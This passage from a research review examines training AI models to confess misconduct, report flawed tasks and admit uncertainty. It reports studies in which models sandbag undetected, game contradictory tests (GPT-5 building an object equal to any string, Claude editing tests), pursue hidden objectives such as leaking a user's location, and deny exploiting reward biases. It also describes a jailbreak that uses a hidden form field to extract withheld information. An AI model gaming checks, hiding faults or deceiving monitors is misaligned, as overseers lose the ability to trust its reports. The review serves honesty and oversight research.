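Barak also hoped that training could make honesty in confessions a reflex, just as it could make a model always write an exclamation mark after the word "apple". A model trained this way might be unable to lie in a confession even if it had a reason to. He thought it could then try to get around the reflex by adding material to its context during the task to make the later confession inaccurate. He said nobody yet knows how to prevent that, but he would regard it as progress if models had to work that hard to cheat.

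Confessions have other limits even when the model is honest. A model cannot report a fault it does not recognise, and it confesses only after the task. If an agent has already deleted a file or sent an email, the confession can only help someone deal with the consequences. The most practical use of confessions may be as bug reports that help developers find training tasks to repair.

They are also difficult to test for the cases that matter most. A researcher commenting on the method said recent work had found it unreliable to test this kind of follow-up question on transcripts the model had not produced. If so, developers would have to rely on misconduct the model actually commits. If it has never done anything seriously harmful in testing, they have no direct way to find out whether it would confess to such behavior.

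### Confessions and the chain of thought

Developers can usually read a model's chain of thought as well as its confession, and Barak and colleagues regard the two as complementary. Training rewards the confession for honesty but shapes the chain of thought mainly to be useful for the task, at least if the developer keeps monitors out of the reward. The chain of thought can therefore reveal something nobody thought to ask about. A confession follows a fixed format, so a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem the questions do not cover.

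However, confessions could remain useful even if models stop reasoning in readable text. Barak and colleagues report that confessions work even for models that use no chain of thought. When a model writes its confession, it can draw on its internal activity from the task, including anything it never put into words, while a separate monitor has only the text. Barak and colleagues do not know how much this helps. One test would be whether a model reports its own conduct more accurately than another model's.

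They made a preliminary comparison using existing OpenAI tests of how well a monitor can detect particular properties of a model's behaviour, giving the monitor the chain of thought, the confession, or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases the confession improved its score. The researchers were not surprised, because many of these tests measure whether the monitor can tell that a hint or a bias influenced the answer, while a confession is meant to reveal wrongdoing. They suggested that a comparison on gaming would be fairer, but the post does not include one.

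Confessions may also miss what a chain-of-thought monitor misses. One critic argued that a model aware enough to keep incriminating hints out of its reasoning would be just as careful in its confessions. Barak was not convinced that a model could necessarily avoid being honest in both places. If the critic is right, the two methods would tend to fail on the same attempts, and using both would add less protection than their separate success rates suggest.

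This question has become more pressing since January. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could sandbag without detection. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Confessions are an obvious candidate, but sandbagging is the test on which confession training appeared to make matters worse.

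### Prospects for use in released models

The September overview does not mention confessions. In the discussion of the January post, Barak had called the research a proof of concept and said it needed more study before OpenAI deployed it. The problem it addresses persists. In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

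Putting confessions into a released model would create a security problem. One participant in a public contest to break models' safeguards described a trick that had worked on more than 20 models. He told the model to answer in a form with several fields and said the user would see only one of them. He also told it to use another field to list the information it was withholding. After a few exchanges, the model often began to fill in that field. A model trained to give a full account of itself on request might be easier to exploit this way.

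Barak agreed that OpenAI would have to train models to ignore fake requests for confessions and accept real ones only in the system message, the part of the prompt that a developer controls. He added that the model only has to report in a confession that it refused a request and why, and can leave out the information it withheld.

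## Whether trained admission carries over to new situations

A developer can reward admissions only on tasks it sets and scores. The admissions it needs most would come from agents doing other kinds of work, where no judge scores the report. Several research groups have trained models to be honest in one setting, then tested them in another. Honesty often carried over, but only after certain kinds of training, and one of the most natural kinds worked badly.

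### From quiz answers to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, taught OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers to quiz questions, then asked it about secret objectives. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, for a total of 770 examples. In each example, the user asks whether the answer was true and the model replies honestly. The researchers fine-tuned the model to produce both the answers and the replies, so it learned to answer wrongly about half the time and to say so when asked. This method, which they call self-report fine-tuning, involves no reward because the model only imitates written examples.

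The tests were four much longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns. The system prompt gave the agent an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. One agent had to book American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and another had to share a user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. Two agents posed as tutors, one to obtain the user's email address and the other to send a suspicious link. A GPT-4.1 monitor that read the transcripts missed almost all of this.

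After each task, an interrogator asked every agent, including those with no hidden objective, to choose between two statements, one of which admitted to having a hidden objective. Li and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that agents admitted with the share of admissions that were true. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0 before fine-tuning and averaged 0.98 afterward.

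The interrogator then asked what the objective was. The table shows the share of the objective's details that agents revealed. In the last column, the system prompt also included an innocent cover story.

| Hidden objective | Untrained model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model with a cover story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour one airline | 0% | 55% | 40% |
| Share the user's location | 0% | 100% | 95% |
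| Obtain the user's email address | 0% | 55% | 7% |
| Send a suspicious link | 0% | 28% | 13% |

The fine-tuned agents pursued their hidden objectives about as successfully as before, so the training improved reporting without reducing misconduct. Their reporting also depended on how the interrogator asked. They gave more denials and refusals when the interrogator started with open-ended questions, and questions about whether the agent was causing harm scored only 0.32 and 0.55.

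Li and colleagues report a false admission rate of 0% to 1%, but their detailed counts imply a higher one. Agents with no hidden objective claimed to have one in 43 of 800 interrogations. All 43 were on two of the tasks, where the rate was about 11%. These counts match the average F1 score of 0.96 that the paper gives for a second wording of the question, so the lower rate may apply only to the first wording.

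Even a 5% rate of false admissions matters when misconduct is rare. Half the agents in the experiment had a hidden objective. If only one in 100 did, about 85% of admissions would be false at the same error rates.

The fine-tuned model may also have revealed its objective partly because it had become less obedient. In a separate test, it followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect, but recommend tests in which an honest answer does not break an instruction.

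### What the training has to correct

Marks argued in the dispute over OpenAI's confessions that honesty training helps only where a model would otherwise have lied. He had heard privately about an experiment that appears in the published version of *Spilling the Beans*. Li and colleagues trained a model only on the replies about whether an answer was true, so it could still read the quiz answers but did not learn to write wrong ones. Its ability to reveal hidden objectives fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and it disclosed no details on any. Marks had described the effect of this training as roughly zero, which is accurate for disclosing details but too strong for detecting hidden objectives.

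GPT-4.1 was already accurate about 99% of the time when asked whether a quiz answer was true, so it had little to learn from the replies alone. Training it only to give wrong answers reduced that accuracy to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. The full method therefore appears to create some dishonesty and then correct it, and the correction carries over to other tasks. In November 2025, Li and colleagues described the method simply as training a model to admit its factual mistakes, but in the published version they say that the training also makes the model commit them.

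Honesty carried over best when the training replies matched what the model believed. The researchers collected hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call those answers false removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true restored much of it. Reversing a random tenth of the replies in the original data also reduced the benefit, which is a reason for caution about using a judge that makes mistakes to reward confessions.

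Instructions during training also affected disclosure. When the training examples included an instruction to admit factual errors, the model revealed no details on two tasks where it had previously revealed some. An instruction to value honesty above everything else increased disclosure on two tasks. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect, in which a model is less likely to adopt a behaviour elsewhere if the training prompt explains it. Training with confession requests that spell out exactly what to admit might therefore carry over less to other situations.

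Teaching a model to answer wrongly also makes it less useful. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original fine-tuned model on factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer, and it got 43% of them wrong. They concluded that developers could use the method to audit a model but not to train one for release.

They tried to fix this by training GPT-4.1 to admit its own mistakes. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the wrong ones. They also trained a comparison model to admit wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gave. The model trained on its own mistakes got 11% of the factual questions wrong, against 48% for the comparison model, but much less of its honesty carried over.

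Chaurasia and colleagues tested models with a prompt that told them to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. They scored each model by subtracting the rate at which it disowned correct answers from the rate at which it disowned wrong ones. The model trained on answers it would never give scored 48 percentage points, while the one trained on its own mistakes scored 5, no better than the untrained model.

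Chaurasia and colleagues found almost the same results for mistakes that the model made often as for mistakes that it made rarely. This counts against the explanation that a model learns honesty only from admitting things it knew were false, since a model may believe its ordinary mistakes. They note that they could not fully separate the effect of the model not believing an answer from the effect of the answer coming from outside the model. They also tested only one model, mostly with one random seed.

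If that explanation is right, training on admissions of deliberate gaming would work better than training on admissions of honest errors. An agent that calls its own code a hack in its reasoning knows that it is gaming the task. A reward for honest reports on ordinary tasks might mostly apply to mistakes the agent had not recognised, and so do little to make it more honest elsewhere.

### A separate channel for honest reports

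A developer could try to avoid these difficulties by giving the model a separate channel for honest reports. The chain of thought is a precedent, since models often state plans there that they leave out of their answers. If training never rewarded dishonesty in that channel, the model might tell the truth there even if it had learned to lie elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues in Marks's group tested whether trained honesty carries over to new situations in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models* (Anthropic, November 2025). They studied 32 deliberately dishonest models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly summary of safety papers. In three of the five test settings, the researchers had trained a model to lie about particular facts. They then trained it to report honestly on unrelated material and checked whether it still lied about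 those facts.

Average honesty across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%. This is good evidence that honesty can carry over to new subjects, because the extra training did not cover the subjects of the lies. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, another summary of the research, gives a higher figure, 65%, for generic honesty fine-tuning. Practice at self-reporting may therefore not be the best way to get honest self-reports.

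The separate channel added no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues marked it with special tags and trained the model to write there in styles unlike its usual one. They also trained the model to lie in its ordinary answers to the same questions that it answered honestly inside the tags. None of these versions did better than training the model to be more honest in general and adding the tags only at test time. Inside the tags, the model repeated the lies from its ordinary answers.

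Marks still thinks a separate channel could work, and Barak regards OpenAI's confession results as evidence that it can. But if dishonesty can spread into a channel where the model was trained only to be honest, rewarding honest confessions may have to counteract whatever dishonesty the model learns from the task's reward.

Models that researchers have trained to lie are also an uncertain test. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models trained to lie and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the truth they were trained to hide. If some of Wang and colleagues' models no longer believed the truth, honesty training could not have made them report it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*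 (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies Chinese models that already censor certain subjects, so the researchers did not have to train them to lie.

### A reporter in removable weights

The wrong answers that self-report fine-tuning produces would matter less if the fine-tuned model reported on work done by a different copy. Li and colleagues tested this by having their fine-tuned model answer questions about transcripts written by ordinary GPT-4.1. Its average F1 score on the main question fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and the share of details it revealed about the airline objective fell from 55% to 15%. It was also easier to mislead with a cover story.

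Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put the reporter and the agent in one model, with the reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model does its task. Afterwards, the developer switches it on and adds a special marker and an instruction to review the response. The reporter writes a review that ends with a pass or a fail. The developer deletes the review before the conversation continues, so the reporter cannot change the model's ordinary behaviour. This is an extreme version of the idea of using the reward for reports to adjust only how a model writes reports, although Dietz and colleagues train on written examples instead of rewards.

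To produce those examples, the researchers gave a model the same task under two prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the review using both prompts and both responses. It therefore had information that a reader of one response would lack, which should discourage the reporter from simply guessing what an outsider would say. The full set contained 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 kinds of fault.

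The main test used a copy of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. For example, it mentioned the populations of countries because it had learned that its grader rewarded this. Half the responses in the test showed such a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased responses detected | Clean responses passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
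| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, reading the responses | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The reporter, with the adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The reporter, with the adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The reporter often named the invented bias, which an outsider could not have known about. Training an outside reviewer might not make up for that missing knowledge. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that lie detectors trained on real examples barely beat untrained ones in unfamiliar settings.

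It is less certain that the reporter recalled why it wrote a response. The model had information about the biases its grader was supposed to have, so it might have recognised them in anyone's writing. The most accurate version reread the whole response with the adapter on, which changed the internal activity that a memory of the task would depend on. The version that kept the original activity was less accurate. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, and the main test did not compare the adapter with the same training applied to the whole model.

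The reporter's honesty did carry over to new kinds of fault. A version trained without examples of gaming or closely related faults also reached 96.0%. In tests on the smaller Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 93.9% on kinds of fault seen in training and 90.6% on others. The exception was invented statistics, which the reporter detected very poorly unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may have nothing to admit in these cases because it may not represent a made-up number as false.

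An automated attacker that targeted the reporter directly needed about four attempts, on average, to make it pass a harmful response. Adding one sentence to the instruction protected a Qwen model through 50 attempts but did not help a Gemma model.

A reporter like this reports only when a developer turns it on. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) describes agents trained to call a reporting tool on their own when they misbehave. After learning to report misconduct they were told to commit, the agents also reported misconduct they chose themselves.

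### When honesty depends on the grader

These methods mostly teach honesty by example, so they do not show whether honesty learned for a reward would carry over to new situations in the same way. The study of o3 by Højmark and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it would. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, while an earlier version was much less sensitive to this. Compared with its behavior before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late version was much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but broke the promise about as often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

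In a second test, where the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report, beliefs about the grader again had a small effect on the early version and a large effect on the late version.

Højmark and colleagues also looked for the trend in choices unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They used documents to teach copies of four successive versions of o3 that the grader preferred one style, while users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law preferred the other. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's average influence grew as training went on. When the documents gave two of the other authorities opposing preferences, their relative influence changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, although the increase was unclear on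 some of the tests.

An agent that confesses only because it expects a reward may stop confessing when a user asks whether a program really works. If it believes the user would give a better rating for good news, it may hide the shortcut it took.

More training on confessions would not necessarily fix such an agent. Højmark and colleagues suggest in OpenAI's post on the research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that it might learn only that confessions are rewarded in one more setting. They cite earlier work in which training against covert misbehaviour carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. A developer could keep scoring a random sample of reports after release, but this would keep the agent honest only if it believed its own report might be sampled.

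The o3 evidence is also limited because it comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The fine-tuning that changed the model's beliefs may also have changed its behaviour in other ways. None of the versions had learned to confess for a reward, so the study does not measure how long such a habit would last. To measure that with the same method, researchers could take two copies of a model trained to confess, teach one that the judge rewards honest reports and the other that it rewards reports of flawless work, and see whether the second still admits to gaming.

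## How much to pay for admitting a fault

An agent rewarded too little for admitting a fault does better to hide it, and one rewarded too much may start reporting faults that don't exist. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out the lower limit for this reward and trained small models with rewards above and below it. They also found an upper limit.

### The break-even payment

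In Bottman and Oblomkov's programming task, the model reads a Python function and a description of what it should do, then answers whether the code is correct. Half the programs are correct. Each of the others contains one change that breaks it, such as subtracting 2 where the formula needs 1. A model that answers "buggy" must also give a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. A checker runs the program and a correct reference version on that input and accepts the counterexample if the program crashes, runs too long or returns a different result from the reference.

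Tests can't confirm the answer "correct" in the same way, because a program that passes them all may still fail on some other input. The model therefore receives a fixed reward, b, whenever it answers "correct". It receives another reward, r, for answering "buggy" with a working counterexample, and nothing if the counterexample fails. The model can game this scheme by bluffing that a buggy program is correct, because it still receives b.

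An honest attempt on a buggy program earns a reward r if the model's counterexample works. If counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov's baseline rule is that honesty survives training when pr/b is greater than 1. One of their models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning, so r has to be more than b/0.735, or about 1.36b. They set b at 0.3, so the break-even reward was about 0.41.

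GRPO makes this comparison within each group of answers. In one run r was 0.388, so pr/b was 0.95. If four of the eight answers to a buggy program bluff and four attempt a counterexample, the bluffs receive a reward of 0.3 each and the attempts receive 0.285 on average. A bluff then has an average advantage of about +0.007 and an attempt about −0.007. This tiny difference favours bluffing in every mixed group and adds up over many groups.

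### What moves the threshold during training

The baseline rule treats p as fixed, but training can raise it. The checker rewards only counterexamples that work, so the model gets better at finding them. A run that starts just below the threshold can therefore cross it if the model still makes enough honest attempts to learn from. If bluffs replace those attempts first, the model stops improving and keeps bluffing.

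Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with logic problems in which the model must decide whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. The model can bluff by claiming without proof that the goal follows. To earn r for saying that it doesn't, the model has to list everything that does follow. In a control condition, they rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting success rate, regardless of the checker's result. The average reward was the same at first, but the model gained nothing by improving.

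At a ratio of 0.95, the model lost most of its honesty in all four runs with the checker and then recovered, ending with honest answers to 68–85% of the problems where bluffing would be rewarded. All four runs with random payments ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, enough to lift the ratio above 1. Only about 1 percentage point of the improvement in the attempts during training came from the model choosing easier problems.

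The other correction is for problems where the unchecked answer is right. Training rewards the model for calling correct programs correct, which also makes it more likely to call buggy ones correct. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated from measurements of the two code models before reinforcement learning that this effect raises the initial threshold from 1 to about 2.1. The effect fades once the model consistently answers "correct" on correct programs, and the threshold returns to 1. A run that starts between these two values should therefore become less honest before it becomes more honest.

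The code runs followed this pattern. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy, and the second is the share of correct programs that it called correct. Each row reports one run per model.

| Payment for a working counterexample (pr/b) | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66%, 80% | 65%, 74% |
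| 0.95 | 0%, 100% | 3%, 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, 97% | 49%, 94% |
| 2 | 74%, 79% | 66%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 45% | 87%, 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B flagged none of the buggy programs as buggy at step 30, 1% at step 60, and 39% by step 100. A developer who had stopped at step 60 would have concluded that the reward for admitting a fault was too small. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training, the dip disappeared and the model soon flagged every program as buggy, including correct ones.

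### How well the rule predicted the results

The researchers tried the rule in seven settings, of which four used logic problems, two used code and one used school mathematics. They count a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gives the checked kind of answer on 20% or less of the problems that call for it. No run above the threshold was still collapsed at the end. On one set of logic problems, one of two runs at a ratio of 0.93 recovered, as did all four at 0.95. A mathematics run at 0.94 never collapsed.

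For code, the result is imprecise. Bottman and Oblomkov can place the threshold only between 0.95 and 2, and they class three runs above the threshold as undecided because the model ended up calling only 39–58% of buggy programs buggy. Their better evidence is a forecast for harder logic problems at a ratio of 0.92, recorded before the runs finished. They gave each run with the checker a 4–13% chance of surviving and predicted that every run with random rewards would collapse. All three runs with random rewards collapsed. None of the three with the checker survived, although only one collapsed outright.

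A similar comparison seems to predict gaming more generally. Bottman and Oblomkov report that *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used the direction of GRPO's first push to predict whether a scheme for auditing attempts would suppress reward hacking, and that the prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs.

### Paying too much

At a ratio of 3, a working counterexample earned about four times as much as the answer "correct". After training, both code models found far more of the bugs, but they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. In nearly all the other correct programs, they reported bugs that didn't exist, which are false admissions if reporting a fault in a program counts as admitting one. At one point Qwen2.5-Coder-3B called only 13% of correct programs correct.

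These false reports never earned anything. No counterexample can work on a correct program, so "buggy" always scored zero there, while "correct" scored 0.3. The models made false reports because the large reward for "buggy" on buggy programs made that answer more likely on all programs, and the reward for "correct" was too small to offset this. Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements had implied that false reports would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. Rejecting every false report may therefore not prevent them, which also matters for report bounties.

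Both models were less accurate overall after training with the larger reward, at a ratio of 3, than after training at 2. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the right verdict on 73% of an equal mix of buggy and correct programs before reinforcement learning, 76.5% after training at 2 and 69% after training at 3. Phi-3.5-mini's figures were 69.5%, 72% and 69.5%. Real programs might contain fewer bugs. If one in ten were buggy and the error rates stayed the same, about 84% of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's bug reports would be false after training at 3, compared with 72% after training at 2.

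A developer could discard reports whose counterexamples fail, but the checker in this experiment needed a correct reference program, which someone asking for a code review would not have. Bottman and Oblomkov cite similar results from other studies. In one, a model trained to find bugs, with unit tests as the only reward, learned to report bugs in correct code. In another, training against flattery raised the share of true statements that a model called false from 38.5% to 51.5%.

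Rewarding admissions too highly did much less damage on the logic problems. After training at a ratio of 3, the model still recognised 98% of the goals that followed from the rules. A claim that a goal followed earned 1 with a valid proof and 0.6 without one, so a proved answer earned more than a bluff. Where a developer can check that nothing is wrong, giving a verified clean report a higher reward than an unverified one should therefore leave more room to reward admissions.

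The break-even rule also suggests that a small bonus for admitting a fault could replace a heavy penalty as the remedy for the subtle tampering that a critic of OpenAI's confessions described. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of honest confessions and 99.9% of reports that omit the tampering. Rewarding a confession that names a fault about 5.2% more then makes honesty the better choice, because 0.95 × 1.052 slightly exceeds 0.999. A bonus this small gives little reason to invent faults if the judge catches at least a fifth of the invented ones and accepts most true reports that nothing went wrong. The code results are a reason not to make the bonus much larger.

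### Paying for "I don't know"

In the code task, a model can earn reward without being checked by denying a fault. On a mathematics problem with a known solution, the grader checks every answer but cannot check the admission "I don't know". Raising the reward for admissions then has the opposite risk, that the model stops trying.

Most tests of language models give no credit for that admission. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This scoring sets b to zero in the break-even rule. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric the admission might still score lower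 than an answer with invented facts.

This scoring can favour the less reliable of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly every question, but more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

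Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

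They designed this rule for tests, but other researchers have used similar scores as training rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov did so with Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering everything broke even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. When the penalty was a quarter or 80% of that, the trained model responded "I don't know" to only 1–3% of new problems. When it was four times the break-even penalty, the model did so on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training.

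Even with a penalty of 9.4, a careful student would answer any question they had more than a 90% chance of getting right. Training instead pushed the model towards giving the same response to easy and hard problems, much as it had pushed the code models towards calling everything buggy. A penalty 25% above break-even did not cause this problem. The model's accuracy rose past the 75% that this penalty requires, and it still answered 94% of problems.

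In both tasks, training pushed agents towards whichever answer earned a reward without being checked, once that reward was higher than the reward for attempting the task. A developer who wants more admissions therefore needs to know whether admissions or denials go unchecked before deciding which to reward more.

### Training a model to say it without giving up

A model's average reward can rise as it becomes useless by refusing every problem. At the harshest GSM8K penalty, a model that answers everything scores about −2.1 per problem on average, while a model that answers nothing scores zero. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may keep refusing. Once it almost never answers, it produces too few answers for training to reinforce the good ones. The usual deduction for moving away from the original model weakens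 at the same time. Their proof covers simplified models, but they also found that within ten training steps a real model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

Many versions of GRPO also distort the penalty by dividing each advantage by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts say "I don't know" and one gives an answer. After the division, that answer has an advantage of about +3.9 if right and −3.9 if wrong, whatever penalty the developer chose. Che and colleagues show that the model then learns as if the penalty were 1, so a developer who wanted answers only above 90% confidence would be training the model to answer above 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division. They calculate that including it would lower the break-even payment on one set of logic problems from about 1.3b to b, but they did not train a model with it.

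Che and colleagues address this by making the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and on how close the stated confidence is to the outcome. The confidence part is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.79 on this part if it reports 70%, but only 0.70 if it claims certainty. The system withholds answers only after training, when confidence falls below a level the developer sets, so the model can't earn easy reward during training by saying "I don't know." In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration, and the system withheld fewer answers.

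Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, kept the admission as an option but changed how training weighs it. They first showed that the range of useful rewards for the safe option can be narrow. A small network could try to reach the goal of a maze for a reward of 1, or retreat to a nearby safe square for a smaller reward. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.1, the network learned to ignore it. At 0.2 the network still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it always retreated. Ordinary training worked better when the safe reward stayed below the agent's current success rate, which is Bottman and Oblomkov's rule with r equal to 1.

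Arora and colleagues' method gives the successes in each group a fixed total weight, however few there are. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, it receives the same weight that eight successes would share. Successes therefore keep their influence on training even when they are rare, as long as some attempts still succeed. On AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts, and correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

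That setting added a line to each problem telling the model to be careful and avoid guessing, while the least cautious setting told it to always attempt an answer. One model learned all the settings, so a developer can choose how readily it admits ignorance. How the model behaves without any such line is a separate question, which matters if its honesty has to last outside training.

### Paying generously, then cutting

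Because the threshold changes, a developer may be able to start with a reward for admission well above break-even and cut it once the model's success rate has risen enough to make honest attempts worth more than bluffs at the smaller reward. On the logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate, p, from 0.77 to about 0.87. They then cut the reward to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95, below break-even, but gave the improved model a ratio of 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. Models trained with the smaller reward from the start had fallen to between 6% and 48% honest before they recovered.

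The schedule made a larger difference on harder logic problems. During the higher-reward phase, the model earned reward only for answers with valid proofs or complete lists of what logically followed. After the reward was cut, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs, while models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to 4–15% honest before ending at 20–47%.

The first phase should keep the checker. When Bottman and Oblomkov gave rewards at random during that phase, p did not rise, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut, then recovered to 83%. That recovery suggests that their rule for when to cut may be stricter than necessary.

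They did not try the schedule on code, where too large a reward for admission had caused the most false admissions. Starting at a ratio of 3 there might teach a model to routinely report bugs that aren't there, and nobody has tested whether lowering the reward would undo the habit. Their models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. A developer would also have to measure p for the faults it cares about, which is harder for an agent's own misconduct than for a bug in a short function.

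### What a bluffing model still represents

A model might bluff because training has destroyed its ability to tell whether a problem's goal follows from the rules. If so, a better reward for admitting a fault would come too late. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They fitted it before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier logic problems. Given one problem whose goal followed from the rules and one whose goal did not, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

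The models' activity therefore still differed between goals that followed and goals that did not, though this does not prove that the models used the difference when they chose to bluff. The probe's scores had also shifted, so with its original cutoff it classed 55–98% of the goals that did not follow as following, matching the models' false answers. Developers who used such a probe to catch bluffing would have to reset its cutoff as training went on, using problems with known answers.

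## Letting agents stop, report a flawed task or game with permission

Exit options, report bounties and inoculation prompting all give an agent an alternative to gaming a task against its developer's wishes. Researchers have tried exit options mainly on released models, and they have tried inoculation prompting in training. Report bounties are still a proposal.

### An exit option on impossible tasks

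Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made two versions of standard programming tasks, both impossible to pass honestly. In one, they changed the expected result of a single test, so that a function meant to return 4 had to return 5. In the other, they kept the original test and added the false one, so that the function had to return both. The agents' instructions gave the written specification priority over the tests. The harder set has 349 tasks in each version, drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. Zhong and colleagues kept a task only if the project's own repair failed the altered tests.

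GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any string, so two incompatible comparisons both succeeded. The instructions told agents to stop and explain any flawed test, but the run continued even if they did, with an error message after each failed submission. The researchers then let agents that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention". Gaming fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance on ordinary tasks as relatively small.

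The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had gamed about half of these tasks. Zhong and colleagues do not explain the difference. Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, so Opus may have treated a contradictory test as one more bug to fix.

On simpler, single-function problems, changing the prompt's wording alone could prevent most gaming. GPT-5 gamed 92% of the contradictory problems under a loose prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, leaving much more gaming for the exit option to prevent.

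### What newer models do with permission to report

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gave seven 2026 models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Two Claude models never gamed the tasks, while GPT-5.6 did so in 86% of its attempts. In a follow-up, the researchers told the models to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and said that reporting it was an acceptable outcome. The models gamed none of the tasks in 280 attempts and reported the conflict in 279. Under the original instructions, the five models that gamed had done so in 88% of comparable attempts.

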